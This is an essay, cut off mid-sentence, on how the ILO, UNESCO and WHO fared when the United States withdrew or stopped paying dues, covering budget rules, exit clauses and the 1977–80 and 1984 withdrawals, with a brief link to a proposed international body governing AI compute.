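# How international organizations fared after the United States withdrew or stopped paying

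## How UN agencies are funded and how a member leaves

The United States pays more in dues than any other member of the United Nations, and it has several times left a UN agency or stopped paying one. It quit the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards, in 1977 and rejoined in 1980. It has left UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, twice, in 1984 and 2018, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. For some years before the 2018 exit, it remained a member of UNESCO without paying. In January 2026 it declared that it had left the World Health Organization (WHO). These cases are evidence on whether an international organization can do its job after its largest payer leaves.

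These cases are relevant to a compute body, a proposed international organization that could monitor, limit or pause the use of large amounts of compute. Compute is the computing power, mainly specialized chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. The United States could leave a compute body too, or stop paying for it. How useful the older cases are as a guide to what would happen then depends partly on the body's design.

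### Dues, gifts and the scale of assessments

UN agencies receive two kinds of money. Assessed contributions are membership dues, set for each state as a fixed percentage of the regular budget. Voluntary contributions are money beyond dues, which the donor usually earmarks for a particular programme. Under the financial regulations in WHO's *Basic documents* (2020), a member's financial obligations are limited to its assessed contribution, so a government can end its voluntary grants without breaching its obligations as a member. WHO can spend dues on anything in its approved budget. Its director-general may also accept gifts with conditions attached, as long as the conditions fit the agency's objectives, but money that a donor has tied to one disease cannot then pay for work on another.

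Voluntary funding can stop long before a member leaves. By May 2025, while the United States was still a member, the ILO had shut about 50 projects that depended on American funding and laid off around 200 of its roughly 3,500 staff, according to The Jakarta Post's *ILO wracked by unprecedented crisis* (2025).

The UN General Assembly sets each country's share of the dues in a scale of assessments, which it revises every three years. The guiding principle is capacity to pay, according to Global Policy Forum's *Member States' Assessed Share of the UN Budget*. The calculation for the 2025–2027 scale, described in the UN Committee on Contributions' *Regular budget and working capital fund*, starts from gross national income, averaged over periods of three and six years, and then makes allowances for debt and for income per head below the average of all members. No state pays less than 0.001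 percent or more than 22 percent, and the least developed countries each pay at most 0.01 percent.

Only the United States is at that ceiling. China has the next-largest share, at 20.004 percent in a UN table for the same years. Because the shares must add up to 100 percent, the ceiling raises other members' bills by the amount it cuts from the American bill.

The ceiling used to be 25 percent, but the Assembly lowered it in December 2000. Under the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2001), the United States softened the change by paying a one-off sum equal to 3 percent of the 2001 assessment, which reduced other members' dues. A companion decision, *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2000), provided for a review at the end of 2003, when the Assembly could adjust the ceiling again depending on the level of unpaid dues.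 In the talks on the scale for 2013–2015, the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, proposed going back to 25 percent, but the United States defeated the proposal. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Must Enforce Peacekeeping Cap to Lower America’s U.N. Assessment*, a paper that argues for lower American dues, estimates that the change would have cost the United States another $81 million a year. A lower ceiling also reduces the budget shortfall if the largest payer leaves.

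WHO uses the UN scale, with small corrections for its own membership. When a member leaves, the agency can either divide the missing share among the rest or do without it. WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025), which the secretariat issued a few weeks after the American notice of withdrawal, uses the second option, called the "78% model". The secretariat calculates every member's dues as though the United States were still paying, removes the American 22 percent, and plans for a smaller budget, so no other member's bill rises because of the exit. Dividing the missing share among the remaining members would have raised each bill by about 28 percent (22 divided by 78).

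### Two-year budgets and the cost of staff

Most UN agencies budget for two years at a time, a period called a biennium. WHO's member states approve its budget the year before the biennium starts and owe their dues in two equal instalments, one on 1 January of each year. An instalment still unpaid a year later counts as one year in arrears. The approved budget only authorizes spending, and if income falls short, the director-general has to revise the plans.

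Agencies keep a working capital fund, a pool of cash that covers spending when members pay their dues late. The UN's fund stood at $250 million for 2025, according to a UN assessment document, and members advance the money in proportion to their dues. WHO draws on its working capital fund first and then borrows from its other cash reserves, though never from trust funds. It repays both when the arrears come in. This works well when a government pays a few months late because of its budget cycle. If the dues never arrive, the agency has spent its reserves and has no income to replace them.

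Staff costs make the problem worse because dismissing employees takes notice and severance pay, so an agency may have to spend more before it saves on salaries. Devex's *Member states allow WHO to use reserves for salaries and severance* reported that WHO faced a salary shortfall of $317 million for 2025, even after freezing hiring and limiting travel. WHO's members suspended one of its financial regulations so that it could pay staff out of reserves.

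### Leaving

The three agencies have different rules on exit. A member of the ILO must give two years' notice. Under the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919), the notice takes effect only if the member has met all its financial obligations by then. Any ILO conventions it has ratified still bind it for the period set out in each.

A state that gives notice of withdrawal from UNESCO leaves on 31 December of the following year, so the wait ranges from one year to nearly two. The United States announced its latest exit in July 2025, effective at the end of December 2026, as UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from educational and cultural agency* (2025) reported. A state can leave without paying what it owes, but under UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) it still owes the money afterwards. In its letter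 of December 1984, printed in *United States Withdrawal from UNESCO*, the United States accepted that it would still owe whatever was outstanding on the last day of that year. In 1995 UNESCO's General Conference voted for a uniform notice period of 24 months, but the amendment needs acceptance by two thirds of the member states and had not received it by 2022.

WHO's constitution has no exit clause. The drafters left one out on purpose because they thought the struggle against disease had to include every country, according to a report by WHO's director-general quoted in *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (Fletcher, 2026). Only the United States reserved a right to withdraw. Congress did so when it approved membership in 1948, on condition that the country gave one year's notice and met its financial obligations in full for WHO's "current fiscal year". The World Health Assembly,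 the meeting of all WHO's members, accepted the American ratification on those terms.

*Can the US Leave the WHO?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) points out that the wording leaves unclear whether the fiscal year in question is the year of the notice or the year of the exit. The ambiguity made little difference in practice. The United States gave notice on 22 January 2025 and declared itself out a year later, when, by WHO's count, it still owed $260.6 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. Washington regards the exit as complete, but WHO has not accepted it.

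States without such a reservation have stopped participating. The Soviet Union and six allied governments announced their departure from WHO in 1949 and 1950. WHO refused to recognize the withdrawals, listed the states as inactive members, and a few years later let them return after paying a fraction of their unpaid dues. Argentina announced its withdrawal in 2025, and in May 2026 the Assembly took note of the letter and decided that no further action was desirable for the moment, according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*.

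The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas write on the website Good Authority that they know of no case in which an organization refused to let a member withdraw, even where the treaty had no exit clause. The Soviet episode supports them in practice, though it looks like a counterexample on paper, because WHO could not make the seven governments attend or pay. The exit rules seem to affect what a large state owes afterwards and how easily it can return more than whether it can leave.

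### Staying without paying, and threatening to leave

Withdrawal legally ends a country's membership. Defunding means that a country stops paying but remains a member, and it needs no notice. For the United States, it may not even need a new decision by Congress, which has not earmarked money for WHO by name. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* describes how Congress has approved lump sums and left the executive branch some freedom to decide how much WHO gets.

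The United States stopped paying its UNESCO dues in 2011 because US laws required it to. More recently, it has fallen behind on its payments to the ILO. Members owe the ILO more than 260 million Swiss francs, about a third of its two-year budget, and the United States owes more than 173 million of that, according to the trade union federation IndustriALL. China and Germany were also behind.

The formal penalty for not paying is the eventual loss of the vote. An ILO member loses its vote when its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the preceding two full years. A UNESCO member loses its vote, and cannot sit on the Executive Board, if it owes more than its dues for the current and previous years combined. Under both rules, a fully paid-up state with constant dues that stops paying keeps its vote for two years and loses it at the start of the third, unless the other members accept that the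 failure to pay was beyond its control.

WHO's constitution lets the Assembly decide whether to suspend a member's vote over unpaid dues. Since 1988 the Assembly has used a threshold of two full years' dues, and the suspension normally begins at a later session, according to WHO's *Status of collection of assessed contributions* (2022). In May 2026 a committee of the Assembly agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the dues for 2024 and 2025 were still unpaid, Health Policy Watch reported in *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. The suspension would begin more than three years after the first of those instalments fell due, and it seems unlikely to sway a government that says it has already left.

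About 90 percent of threats to leave an international organization never lead to a withdrawal, according to a count cited in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026). Even after giving formal notice, a country can take it back until the waiting period ends. In 2018 the first Trump administration announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates mail between countries, but took the announcement back in time after obtaining lower costs for the United States. An agency that receives a notice therefore has to plan for a loss that may not happen, and cutting spending too early also does harm.

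### A worked example

Suppose an agency has a two-year budget of $400 million, all of it from dues. Each year it plans to spend $140 million, or 70 percent, on staff and $60 million on everything else, from rent to field projects. One member pays 22 percent of the dues, or $44 million a year. That member pays for the first year and leaves at the end of it.

The agency now has $156 million for a year in which it planned to spend $200 million. The $44 million loss is 11 percent of the two-year budget but 22 percent of the remaining year's budget, because the agency has already spent the first year's money. If it keeps all its staff, it has to cut the $60 million for other costs by 73 percent.

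If the agency cuts evenly instead, $30.8 million must come from staff costs. If consultation and notice periods keep everyone on the payroll for six months, each abolished post saves only half a year's pay. The agency then has to abolish posts worth $61.6 million a year, 44 percent of its payroll, to save that much within the year. Severance pay would push the figure higher. A working capital fund of $20 million would cover less than half the gap, and could do so only once.

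Withholding dues can do more damage to an agency than leaving with dues paid. If the same member had also withheld its first-year dues, and the agency had borrowed because it expected them to arrive late, the gap in the second year would be $88 million, more than the agency spends on everything except staff.

The ILO's real figures are similar in scale. The United States accounts for 22 percent of an $880 million budget for 2026–2027, according to Deccan Herald's *More than 200 jobs cut at International Labour Organization* (2025), or roughly $97 million a year. In an internal document from late 2025, the ILO considered a cut of $93 million, close to one year of American dues, and estimated that it would eliminate nearly 300 posts. That was about 8 percent of the workforce, according to BusinessWorld's *ILO could face job losses if US does not pay dues* (2025), far milder than in the invented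 case. This is probably partly because the ILO was planning before the two-year budget period began and had two years to find the savings.

### Four measures

Four measures make the American exits comparable. The first is the share of the agency's budget lost, counting both dues and voluntary contributions, and how much time the agency had to adjust. The second is how much money came from substitute donors, meaning states or foundations that pay more after another donor leaves, and whether they earmarked it. The third is lost work and influence, which covers closed programmes, abolished posts, and whether governments kept using the agency's standards and taking part in its decisions. This is the hardest to quantify, and a balanced budget can hide much of the loss. The fourth is whether the United States came back, how long it stayed away, why it returned, and whether it paid what it owed.

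## The International Labour Organization without the United States, 1977 to 1980

The United States left the ILO in November 1977 after 43 years of membership, and this exit is the easiest of the exits to measure. The US government gave the full two years' notice and left eight weeks before a new two-year budget period began, so the ILO could plan a whole budget without American money. Washington had also paid its dues by then, according to Joyner's *The United States' Withdrawal from the ILO*, although Congress had twice withheld them in the years before.

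### Governments, employers and workers

The Versailles peace conference created the ILO in 1919, partly because the victorious governments feared that revolution would spread from Russia to Western Europe. Its labour standards cover matters such as forced labour, safety at work and the right to form a union. A standard can be a convention, which binds the states that ratify it, or a recommendation, which is only guidance. Independent experts check whether states apply the conventions they have ratified, and a committee of the ILO's annual conference discusses the findings. The ILO also advises poorer countries. *The United States' Withdrawal from the International Labor Organization* (Beigbeder, 1979) reports that the ILO had more than 700 experts working on about 600 projects in the late 1970s.

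Unlike other UN agencies, the ILO is tripartite, meaning that employers and workers sit in it alongside governments. Each member state sends four delegates to the International Labour Conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, who vote separately. In the 1970s the Governing Body, which directs the ILO between conferences, had 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers. The American worker delegate came from the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US trade unions, and the employer delegate from the US Chamber of Commerce. Either group could therefore undermine American membership by walking out.

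The ILO's structure presumes that unions and employers are independent of their governments. In communist countries and many others, they were not. The Conference had tolerated this since 1927, when it seated a worker delegate from a fascist-controlled union in Italy. A 1954 inquiry concluded that a strict test of independence might exclude delegates from a large share of the members. Meanwhile, decolonization had brought in dozens of new states. By Joyner's figures, the United States and the other industrial democracies supplied 68 percent of the budget by 1977 and had 15 percent of the votes.

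### From a Soviet appointment to Kissinger's letter

Within weeks of becoming director-general in 1970, Wilfred Jenks appointed a Soviet citizen, Pavel Astapenko, as an assistant director-general. The US government had not reacted when WHO made a similar appointment 11 years earlier. But George Meany, the president of the AFL-CIO and a fierce anti-communist, protested that the Soviet Union was gaining too much influence. After he testified in the House of Representatives, Congress withheld half of the American dues for 1970 and all of those for 1971, about $11.5 million in total, according to *UNESCO and the ILO* (Allen, 1985). The United States paid the money later.

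John Dunlop, the labor secretary in 1975, thought this early attempt at defunding had been "mildly successful in reducing political attacks", but added that many governments believed the United States had violated its treaty obligations. Seidman (1975) passed that assessment to the president in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for Economic Affairs (Seidman) to President Ford*, when the cabinet was considering a more drastic step.

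By then the dispute had shifted to the Middle East. In 1974 the Conference condemned Israel for racism and for violating union rights in the occupied territories, before any expert body had examined the charges. In June 1975 it admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) as an observer, after rejecting a proposal that any liberation movement seeking this status should accept every member state's right to exist. The American delegates walked out, and Congress again stopped paying the dues.

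That November, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger gave notice of withdrawal in a letter that listed four complaints. Governments controlled many of the worker and employer delegates, which eroded tripartite representation. The Conference was selective about human rights and ignored abuses in communist states. It denied countries due process by condemning them without the investigations that the ILO's own procedures required. It spent too much time on political disputes that belonged elsewhere in the UN.

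Ford's cabinet hoped that sending a letter of notice would make leaving the ILO unnecessary. Dunlop pointed out that only a notice could set an end date for American dues, and he warned that the AFL-CIO would oppose any further payment until the letter went out. Kissinger did not want to leave. He soon told NATO colleagues that the letter was needed to stop Meany from getting all American money for the UN cut off, according to records cited in *The Will to Develop Isn't Enough*, Williams's (2020) history of the ILO in the Cold War.

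### Carter's decision

The United States got some of what it wanted during the notice period. Neither the 1976 nor the 1977 Conference passed a resolution against Israel, and in 1976 the members adopted a convention on consultation between governments, employers and unions. In June 1977, however, the United States lost two votes it cared about. A proposal to screen out political resolutions that bypassed the ILO's procedures received 134 votes to 2 but failed because 219 delegates abstained, leaving the vote short of the 227 needed for a quorum. Abstentions also defeated a committee report that criticized the Soviet Union and seven other states for breaching labour standards.

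President Jimmy Carter's advisers disagreed about whether to leave the ILO. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to wait another year. Labor Secretary Ray Marshall wanted to leave, as did the AFL-CIO and the Chamber of Commerce. Two large unions, the auto workers and the machinists, preferred to stay. Japan, the nine governments of the European Community and the Pope also asked Carter not to leave. On 1 November he ended American membership in a three-sentence announcement, *International Labor Organization Statement on the Termination of U.S. Membership* (1977), and promised to return once the ILO was "again true to its proper principles and procedures".

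Kissinger's four complaints do not fully explain the decision to leave. As Beigbeder observes, the United States had tolerated government-controlled delegates for decades. It also stayed in UNESCO and WHO, where majorities passed similar resolutions against Israel. In May 1978, six months after the exit, the World Health Assembly condemned Israeli medical services in the occupied territories. Two weeks earlier, the American health secretary had told the same meeting that his government was committed to WHO. Washington accused several agencies of "politicization," a word Imber (1989) uses in the subtitle of *The USA, ILO, UNESCO and IAEA*.

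Unlike the other organizations, the ILO had Meany as an opponent. Carter needed lobbyists from Meany's AFL-CIO for his energy bill and for the treaties handing over the Panama Canal, and Joyner and Williams both conclude that domestic politics decided the withdrawal. Joyner adds that Congress would probably have blocked the dues even if Carter had kept the United States in the ILO. If so, the ILO would otherwise have had a member that did not pay, which would have been harder to budget for than a withdrawal.

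### A quarter of the budget

The ILO had planned to spend $169 million in 1978–79, and American dues would have covered 25 percent of that, or $42.3 million. Ten days after the United States left, Director-General Francis Blanchard cut the programme by $36.6 million. He asked the remaining members to cover the other $5.7 million with voluntary contributions. Beigbeder reports that by June 1978 they had exceeded the target by about $1 million.

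Substitute donors replaced about $6.7 million of the $42.3 million gap, or 16 percent, assuming that they all paid what they had pledged. Spending cuts had to cover nearly all the rest. The share was low partly because Blanchard's appeal asked for only 13 percent of the gap. Nobody tested whether members would have given two or three times as much, but the appeal exceeded its target by only $1 million, which does not suggest that they were willing to give much more.

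Thirty states contributed. Japan and Iraq pledged $1 million each and West Germany $700,000. The Netherlands, Norway and Sweden each gave between $300,000 and $400,000, and Britain, France, Canada, Saudi Arabia and India were among those that gave between $125,000 and $250,000. Fiji and Papua New Guinea sent smaller sums. The Soviet Union, its Eastern European allies and China did not contribute. The Soviet Union now paid more in dues than any other member, but it passed up the chance to gain influence by giving extra.

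The loss was smaller as a share of the ILO's total spending. Most of its technical assistance money, some $35 million, came from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which the United States kept funding at $100 million a year. If the $35 million is an annual figure, the missing dues of about $21 million a year were between a sixth and a fifth of the ILO's total income. According to Allen, the United States also gave about $250,000 directly to an ILO technical programme while it was not a member.

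Accounts of the job losses differ. Beigbeder counts 110 abolished posts, about 4 percent of a staff of 2,618. Williams writes that the ILO dismissed 230 people, which matches the reduction the ILO announced in November 1977. In early 1978 the staff agreed to a pay cut intended to save 150 jobs, which probably explains much of the difference. On either count, the ILO lost a far smaller share of its staff than of its dues.

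The cuts to publications and meetings were more visible. The ILO stopped its *Legislative Series*, a well-regarded collection of national labour laws, and nearly eliminated its publications on training. It postponed meetings of its industrial committees and put off a session of its African advisory committee until 1980. It also reduced its European branch offices and regional services. In his report on 1978, Blanchard listed curtailed research and a considerable reduction in technical assistance, and warned that the organization's "vitality and dynamism" were at risk. He had good reason to stress the damage, since he was trying to get the Americans back.

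A fall in the dollar made things worse. The ILO set its budget in dollars but paid many of its costs in Swiss francs. It had assumed a rate of 2.51 francs to the dollar, but by August 1978 the rate was 1.74, a drop of 31 percent. To keep the budget's real value, the ILO would have needed another $22.5 million from members, more than half of what it lost when the United States left and more than three times what the 30 donors had offered. The ILO would have faced some hardship in these years even if the United States had stayed.

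### No rival and no Soviet takeover

Some observers expected the ILO to collapse. In *Death of the ILO*, an article in the British magazine *The Spectator*, Moonman (1978) predicted that it would disappear as the League of Nations had, and urged Britain to leave and bring its European partners with it. Britain stayed and contributed to the appeal. There had also been talk of Israel and several Western states founding a competing organization under American leadership, but nothing came of it. Israel feared that if it left, Arab states and their supporters could block its return. Beigbeder thought the other Western governments probably believed they could do more from inside.

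American officials had worried most about the Soviet Union. William vanden Heuvel, the US ambassador to the UN in Geneva, warned in August 1978 that Soviet influence was bound to grow the longer the United States stayed out. Beigbeder found no evidence that it had, but he was writing little more than a year after the exit and worked for a UN agency, so he was perhaps hopeful. Williams, working from American and Indian archives four decades later, reaches the same conclusion.

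After the United States left, other Western governments took over leadership of their group. Britain, Canada, the Nordic countries and others set up a caucus of industrialized market economies to coordinate their positions, according to Maul (2019), in *The International Labour Organization*, a history published with the ILO. Iran and Brazil both wanted the empty American seat on the Governing Body, but Iran's delegate spoke of holding it until the United States returned.

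The ILO's ordinary work continued. Membership rose from 134 states after the United States left to 137 in 1978. The committee that hears complaints about union rights kept censuring Argentina's military government, which received an ILO mission in August 1978. Maul calls the financial cuts deep but the political consequences "less dramatic", and the record up to 1980 supports him.

### The return of 1980

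At the June 1978 Conference, a Libyan and Syrian resolution condemning Israel failed for lack of a quorum because most Western delegates abstained, as did delegates from several African and Latin American states. Abstentions had defeated the United States in the same way a year earlier. A cabinet committee in Washington called the result encouraging but did not recommend rejoining. Williams found that Carter had by then privately told officials not to make a serious effort to return.

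The ILO made further concessions in 1979. The Conference introduced a secret ballot, held if 90 delegates asked for it, so that workers and employers could vote against their governments' wishes without their governments knowing. The Governing Body condemned Czechoslovakia for driving political opponents out of their jobs, and authorized inquiries into workers' rights in the Soviet Union and Poland. Blanchard arranged regular missions to the occupied territories and reported their findings to each Conference. He also spent two weeks in Syria, Jordan, Iraq, Qatar and Kuwait, persuading governments, unions and employers not to escalate the dispute while American membership was at stake.

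In December 1979 Marshall, who had pressed for the exit two years earlier, told Carter that the United States should rejoin. Meany had retired the month before. Carter announced the return on 13 February 1980 in *International Labor Organization Statement on the U.S. Decision To Rejoin the Organization* (Carter, 1980). He cited greater independence for worker and employer delegates, investigations that included the Soviet Union, stronger due process and less politicization. The AFL-CIO and an American employers' organization supported him.

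### Whether leaving worked

Carter presented the reforms as a vindication of the withdrawal. The timing and the motives of the people involved support his view. Blanchard needed the money, European governments and Japan badly wanted the Americans back, and the secret ballot directly addressed one of Kissinger's complaints. Allen calls the withdrawal a catalyst for the improvements.

Beigbeder doubted that an "empty chair" could reform anything. He accepted that the American absence had probably influenced the 1978 vote on Israel, but thought the gain could prove short-lived, and he saw no effect on the behaviour of other UN agencies. He thought the warning might even have backfired, because the ILO had shown that it could survive. Two days after Carter's announcement, Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1977) had similarly predicted in *The United States and the ILO* that reform would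 not be easier without the leading Western power. However, Beigbeder published before the United States returned, and his article does not cover the secret ballot or the Czechoslovak case, which are the best evidence against his view.

Allen finds it hard to say how much of the ILO's later improvement came from the American exit, because other events also favored it. Egypt's rapprochement with Israel divided the Arab states, and the developing countries' voting bloc had begun to split over economic questions. Abuses in Eastern Europe became easier to raise after the Soviet bloc accepted language on human rights in the Helsinki agreement of 1975. The United States also prepared for ILO meetings much more carefully after it rejoined.

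The United States also settled for less than it had demanded. A secret ballot protects delegates who want to defy their government, but it doesn't make delegates chosen for their loyalty any more independent. Maul doubts that the ILO could have fully met the American demands without giving up the principle that any state could belong. In 1981 communist worker delegates introduced a resolution on disarmament, a subject far from the ILO's work, and the Conference passed it, with the US government's delegates voting in favor. The US withdrawal probably made Blanchard and the Western governments act sooner than they otherwise would have, but the date of the return seems to have depended at least as much on when the AFL-CIO was ready to drop its opposition.

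Williams thinks the withdrawal hurt the ILO more than Maul does. In his account, the loss of American dues "starved" the organization and crippled its World Employment Programme, a campaign against poverty and joblessness in developing countries, and the United States then returned with more control than before. A briefing paper for Carter noted that Blanchard had promised to hire more Americans for senior posts, and that membership would help align ILO programmes with American foreign policy. The evidence for greater American influence is strong, but Williams's claim that the budget kept shrinking after 1980 is harder to accept. The United States was again paying 25 percent of a budget that had reached $254.7 million for 1984–85, according to *Sustaining Improved U.S. Participation in the International Labor Organization Requires New Approaches* (1984), a report by GAO, Congress's audit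 office. That was 51 percent more than the ILO had planned to spend in 1978–79 before the United States left. The increase was roughly in line with American inflation, so the budget had recovered to about its old level in real terms.

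## UNESCO after the United States left in 1984

The United States left UNESCO on 31 December 1984 and stayed out for almost 19 years, more than eight times as long as its absence from the ILO. It left midway through a two-year budget, and Britain and Singapore followed a year later. UNESCO reformed while the United States was away, but mostly after changing its leader in 1987. The United States did not return until a decade after its own State Department had recommended rejoining.

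### Four complaints

Secretary of State George Shultz gave notice in December 1983 that the United States would leave UNESCO. According to GAO's *Improvements Needed in UNESCO's Management, Personnel, Financial, and Budgeting Practices* (1984), the United States complained that UNESCO had taken up political disputes outside its remit, promoted the rights of states over those of individuals, let its budget grow without restraint, and managed its staff and money badly.

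The political disputes began in 1974, when the General Conference, the meeting of all UNESCO's members, adopted three resolutions condemning Israel. UNESCO also kept Israel out of a regional working group, and Congress stopped paying American dues, according to TIME's *Waving Goodbye to UNESCO*. In 1976 Congress paid $3.5 million, the minimum needed to keep the American vote, according to *UNESCO Membership*, a report for Congress (McHugh, 2003). That year the Conference let Israel join the European group, and by 1978 Congress had paid the arrears. Withholding dues had won a concession within two years, although two other resolutions against Israel stayed in force.

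The complaint about states' rights mainly concerned the New World Information and Communication Order. Developing countries argued that a few rich countries supplied most of the world's news and covered poorer ones badly. A 1976 draft declaration would have made states responsible for the international activities of all mass media under their jurisdiction, which Western delegates saw as a threat to press freedom. Other proposals would have licensed journalists or set codes of conduct for them. UNESCO adopted none of these measures, so the Americans were objecting to a hostile debate more than to any rule.

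The United States and five allies proposed a budget of $360.6 million for 1984–85, but the Conference chose a Nordic compromise of $374.4 million by 126 votes to 1, with 10 abstentions. The United States cast the only vote against it. The United States put the real increase at between 3.8 and 5.5 percent over two years, while UNESCO's director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow of Senegal, said the budget had shrunk by 13 percent in constant dollars. GAO's *UNESCO Status of Improvements in Management, Personnel, Financial, and Budgeting Practices* (1992) calculated real growth of 7.9 percent a year for 1984–85. By the same method, the budget had hardly grown between 1979 and 1983.

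Many observers thought M'Bow was a large part of the problem, though Shultz did not mention him in his letter. M'Bow made most of the important decisions and many routine ones himself, so even hiring administrative staff had to wait when he was away. An American official cited a survey in which only 3 percent of UNESCO's employees thought promotions depended on merit.

Congress also had a financial motive. It had frozen its total payments to the five largest international organizations at the 1983 level. McHugh notes that leaving UNESCO and making a reduced final payment freed enough money to pay the other four in full.

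In 1984 the Executive Board, which supervises UNESCO between conferences, set up a reform committee and recommended zero budget growth for 1986–87. The State Department acknowledged some progress but called it inadequate, and ruled out delaying the withdrawal by a year. Most private witnesses at that year's congressional hearings opposed leaving.

### Thirty percent of the dues

American dues for 1984–85 came to $43.1 million a year, 25 percent of what the members owed. UNESCO stood to lose that amount in 1985 from a budget its members had already approved, and M'Bow asked four jurists whether the United States still owed the money. Their opinion appears in *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO*, a set of documents from the time. Three held that the Conference's vote had created a debt for the full two years, and that paying in two instalments only gave members more time. The fourth argued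 that the duty to pay came from membership and ended when a member left.

In 1954, the American delegation proposed that departing members pay for the whole budget period, but it withdrew the amendment. Thirty years later, Shultz maintained that UNESCO owed the United States money. UNESCO eventually accepted a final payment of $25.4 million and had to amend its 1984–85 budget.

At a Board meeting in February 1985, Western governments demanded an immediate 25 percent cut in the next budget, planned at $391 million, but did not get it, according to The Press' *U.N.E.S.C.O. donors fear for agency's future* (1985). The Board recommended that no other member's dues should rise because of the withdrawal, and it asked M'Bow to open an account for donations.

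According to de Prada Bengoa's *El presupuesto de UNESCO (1986-1987)*, the General Conference in Sofia that autumn approved a budget of $398.5 million for 1986–87, as though no member had left. But it put $91.2 million of programmes in reserve, exactly the amount of the missing American dues. A project could leave the reserve only if someone donated the money for it. Western governments had failed to get the budget total lowered, but the reserve largely gave them the spending cut they wanted.

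Britain and Singapore left at the end of 1985. Britain would have paid 4.8 percent of the dues for 1986–87, or $17.5 million, and Singapore 0.1 percent, or about $365,000. Together with the United States, they accounted for $109 million, or 30 percent of all dues. This was about 17 percent of UNESCO's total planned spending, which included some $231 million in voluntary contributions. After Britain and Singapore left, UNESCO moved another $9 million into the reserve, roughly one year of the two countries' dues.

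Few substitute donors seem to have come forward. Voluntary contributions rose from the planned $231 million to $275 million in the 1992–93 budget, a smaller increase than American inflation over those years. GAO found that the regular budget shrank in real terms by 14.3 percent a year in 1986–87, which compounds to about 27 percent from one biennium to the next. That is almost the share of the budget the three countries would have paid. Based on GAO's growth rates, the regular budget for 1992–93 was still nearly a quarter smaller than the one for 1984–85. The ILO, by contrast, had recovered within a few years of the American return.

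UNESCO's staff shrank by a smaller percentage than its budget. It planned for 2,246 posts in 1986 and 2,217 in 1987, then had to cut about 5 percent more because Britain and Singapore also withdrew. GAO counted 2,697 regular staff in 1991, 19 percent fewer than in 1984, which implies a loss of more than 600 people. A salary freeze from 1985 to 1990 probably saved some posts.

### Why only two countries followed

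Britain gave notice of withdrawal in December 1984, acknowledging that UNESCO had made progress that year and naming nine areas for further reform. Other members, including some Western ones, accused Britain of relying on misleading information from the American ambassador to UNESCO, Jean Gerard, who had made a secret lobbying trip in November. *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reported that the Sofia conference ended harmoniously. Even so, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher told Parliament in December 1985 that Britain would leave "unless major reforms are secured" (Hansard, 1985), and it left four weeks later.

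The United States seems likely to have influenced Britain's decision to leave, but the other large contributors, including France, West Germany and Japan, stayed. The two later exits increased UNESCO's loss of funding by about a fifth. TIME reported sympathy abroad for the American decision but no rush to copy it, and quoted a former French minister who said the decision "reeks of isolationism".

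The allies' objections were probably milder, since none of them joined the American vote against the 1984–85 budget. The decision not to raise anyone's dues then removed an obvious reason to leave. The countries that stayed also kept their votes and got much of the budget restraint that the United States had wanted. Members approved every budget from 1986 to 1992 by consensus, and delegates from several major donors told GAO that UNESCO had generally resolved their concerns, especially since 1987.

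### Did the exit produce the reforms?

M'Bow's second term ended in 1987, and he did not win a third. The General Conference replaced him with Federico Mayor, a Spanish biochemist, who served for 12 years. Koïchiro Matsuura, a Japanese diplomat, succeeded Mayor. The main reforms that GAO and McHugh describe took place across all three men's terms.

| Date | Reform | Director-general and setting |
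|---|---|---|
| 1984 | The Board recommends zero growth and sets up a reform committee | M'Bow; American notice period |
| 1986 | Members tell the secretariat to concentrate on priorities; the budget shows new programmes separately from currency costs | M'Bow; United States and Britain gone |
| 1987–88 | Senior managers gain power over hiring and budgets | Mayor; Cold War easing |
| 1989–91 | Stronger internal inspection, staff appraisals based on performance, a third fewer activities | Mayor; Cold War ending |
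| 1999–2001 | Half of the divisions and half of the senior posts go; open competition for top jobs | Matsuura; a decade after the Cold War |

The American notice clearly had some effect, because the Board began work on reform within months of receiving it. The effect of the withdrawal on later reform is less clear. GAO found very little management reform before Mayor's election, almost three years after the exit. A State Department panel set up to watch for improvements concluded that significant change would not happen under M'Bow, and by leaving, the United States had given up its vote on whether he should stay.

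The shortage of money also did not force UNESCO to set priorities. The deepest cut came in 1986–87, yet in 1988–89 UNESCO was still paying for 2,041 separate activities, each as small as a single conference or publication. The number fell to 1,354 in 1990–91, when the budget was growing slightly. GAO checked whether UNESCO had hidden the missing activities inside larger ones and found no sign of it.

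Mayor's motives are better evidence that the exit influenced UNESCO. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that in his first years he concentrated on bringing the United States and Britain back, and moved UNESCO towards less political work, such as literacy and the preservation of cultural sites. The American absence had done little to change M'Bow, but it gave Mayor, who was willing to reform, a reason to do so and an argument to use with member states.

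The quarrel over news and ideology faded largely for reasons other than the American withdrawal. In October 1988 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said his own country was responsible for the "exaggerated ideological approach" that had undermined tolerance at UNESCO. Soviet policy was changing far beyond UNESCO, and the American withdrawal is unlikely to have caused that broader change.

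Some of the problems behind the original complaints also remained after the reforms. In 1991, 73 percent of UNESCO's staff still worked in Paris, almost the same share as in 1984. UNESCO had evaluated the impact of only about 8 percent of its activities, and 42 percent of the consultants' contracts that GAO checked were missing from the personnel department's records.

### Two decades outside

Those weaknesses gave the United States a reasonable case for staying out in 1990, when Secretary of State James Baker told Congress that the time was "not yet ripe" to reconsider membership. The case was much weaker by 1993. In March, GAO reported that UNESCO's members and managers had shown commitment to reform, and in June the State Department recommended rejoining at the 1995 General Conference. In November 1995, President Bill Clinton wrote to Mayor that UNESCO had made great strides, but that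 the United States could not afford to return.

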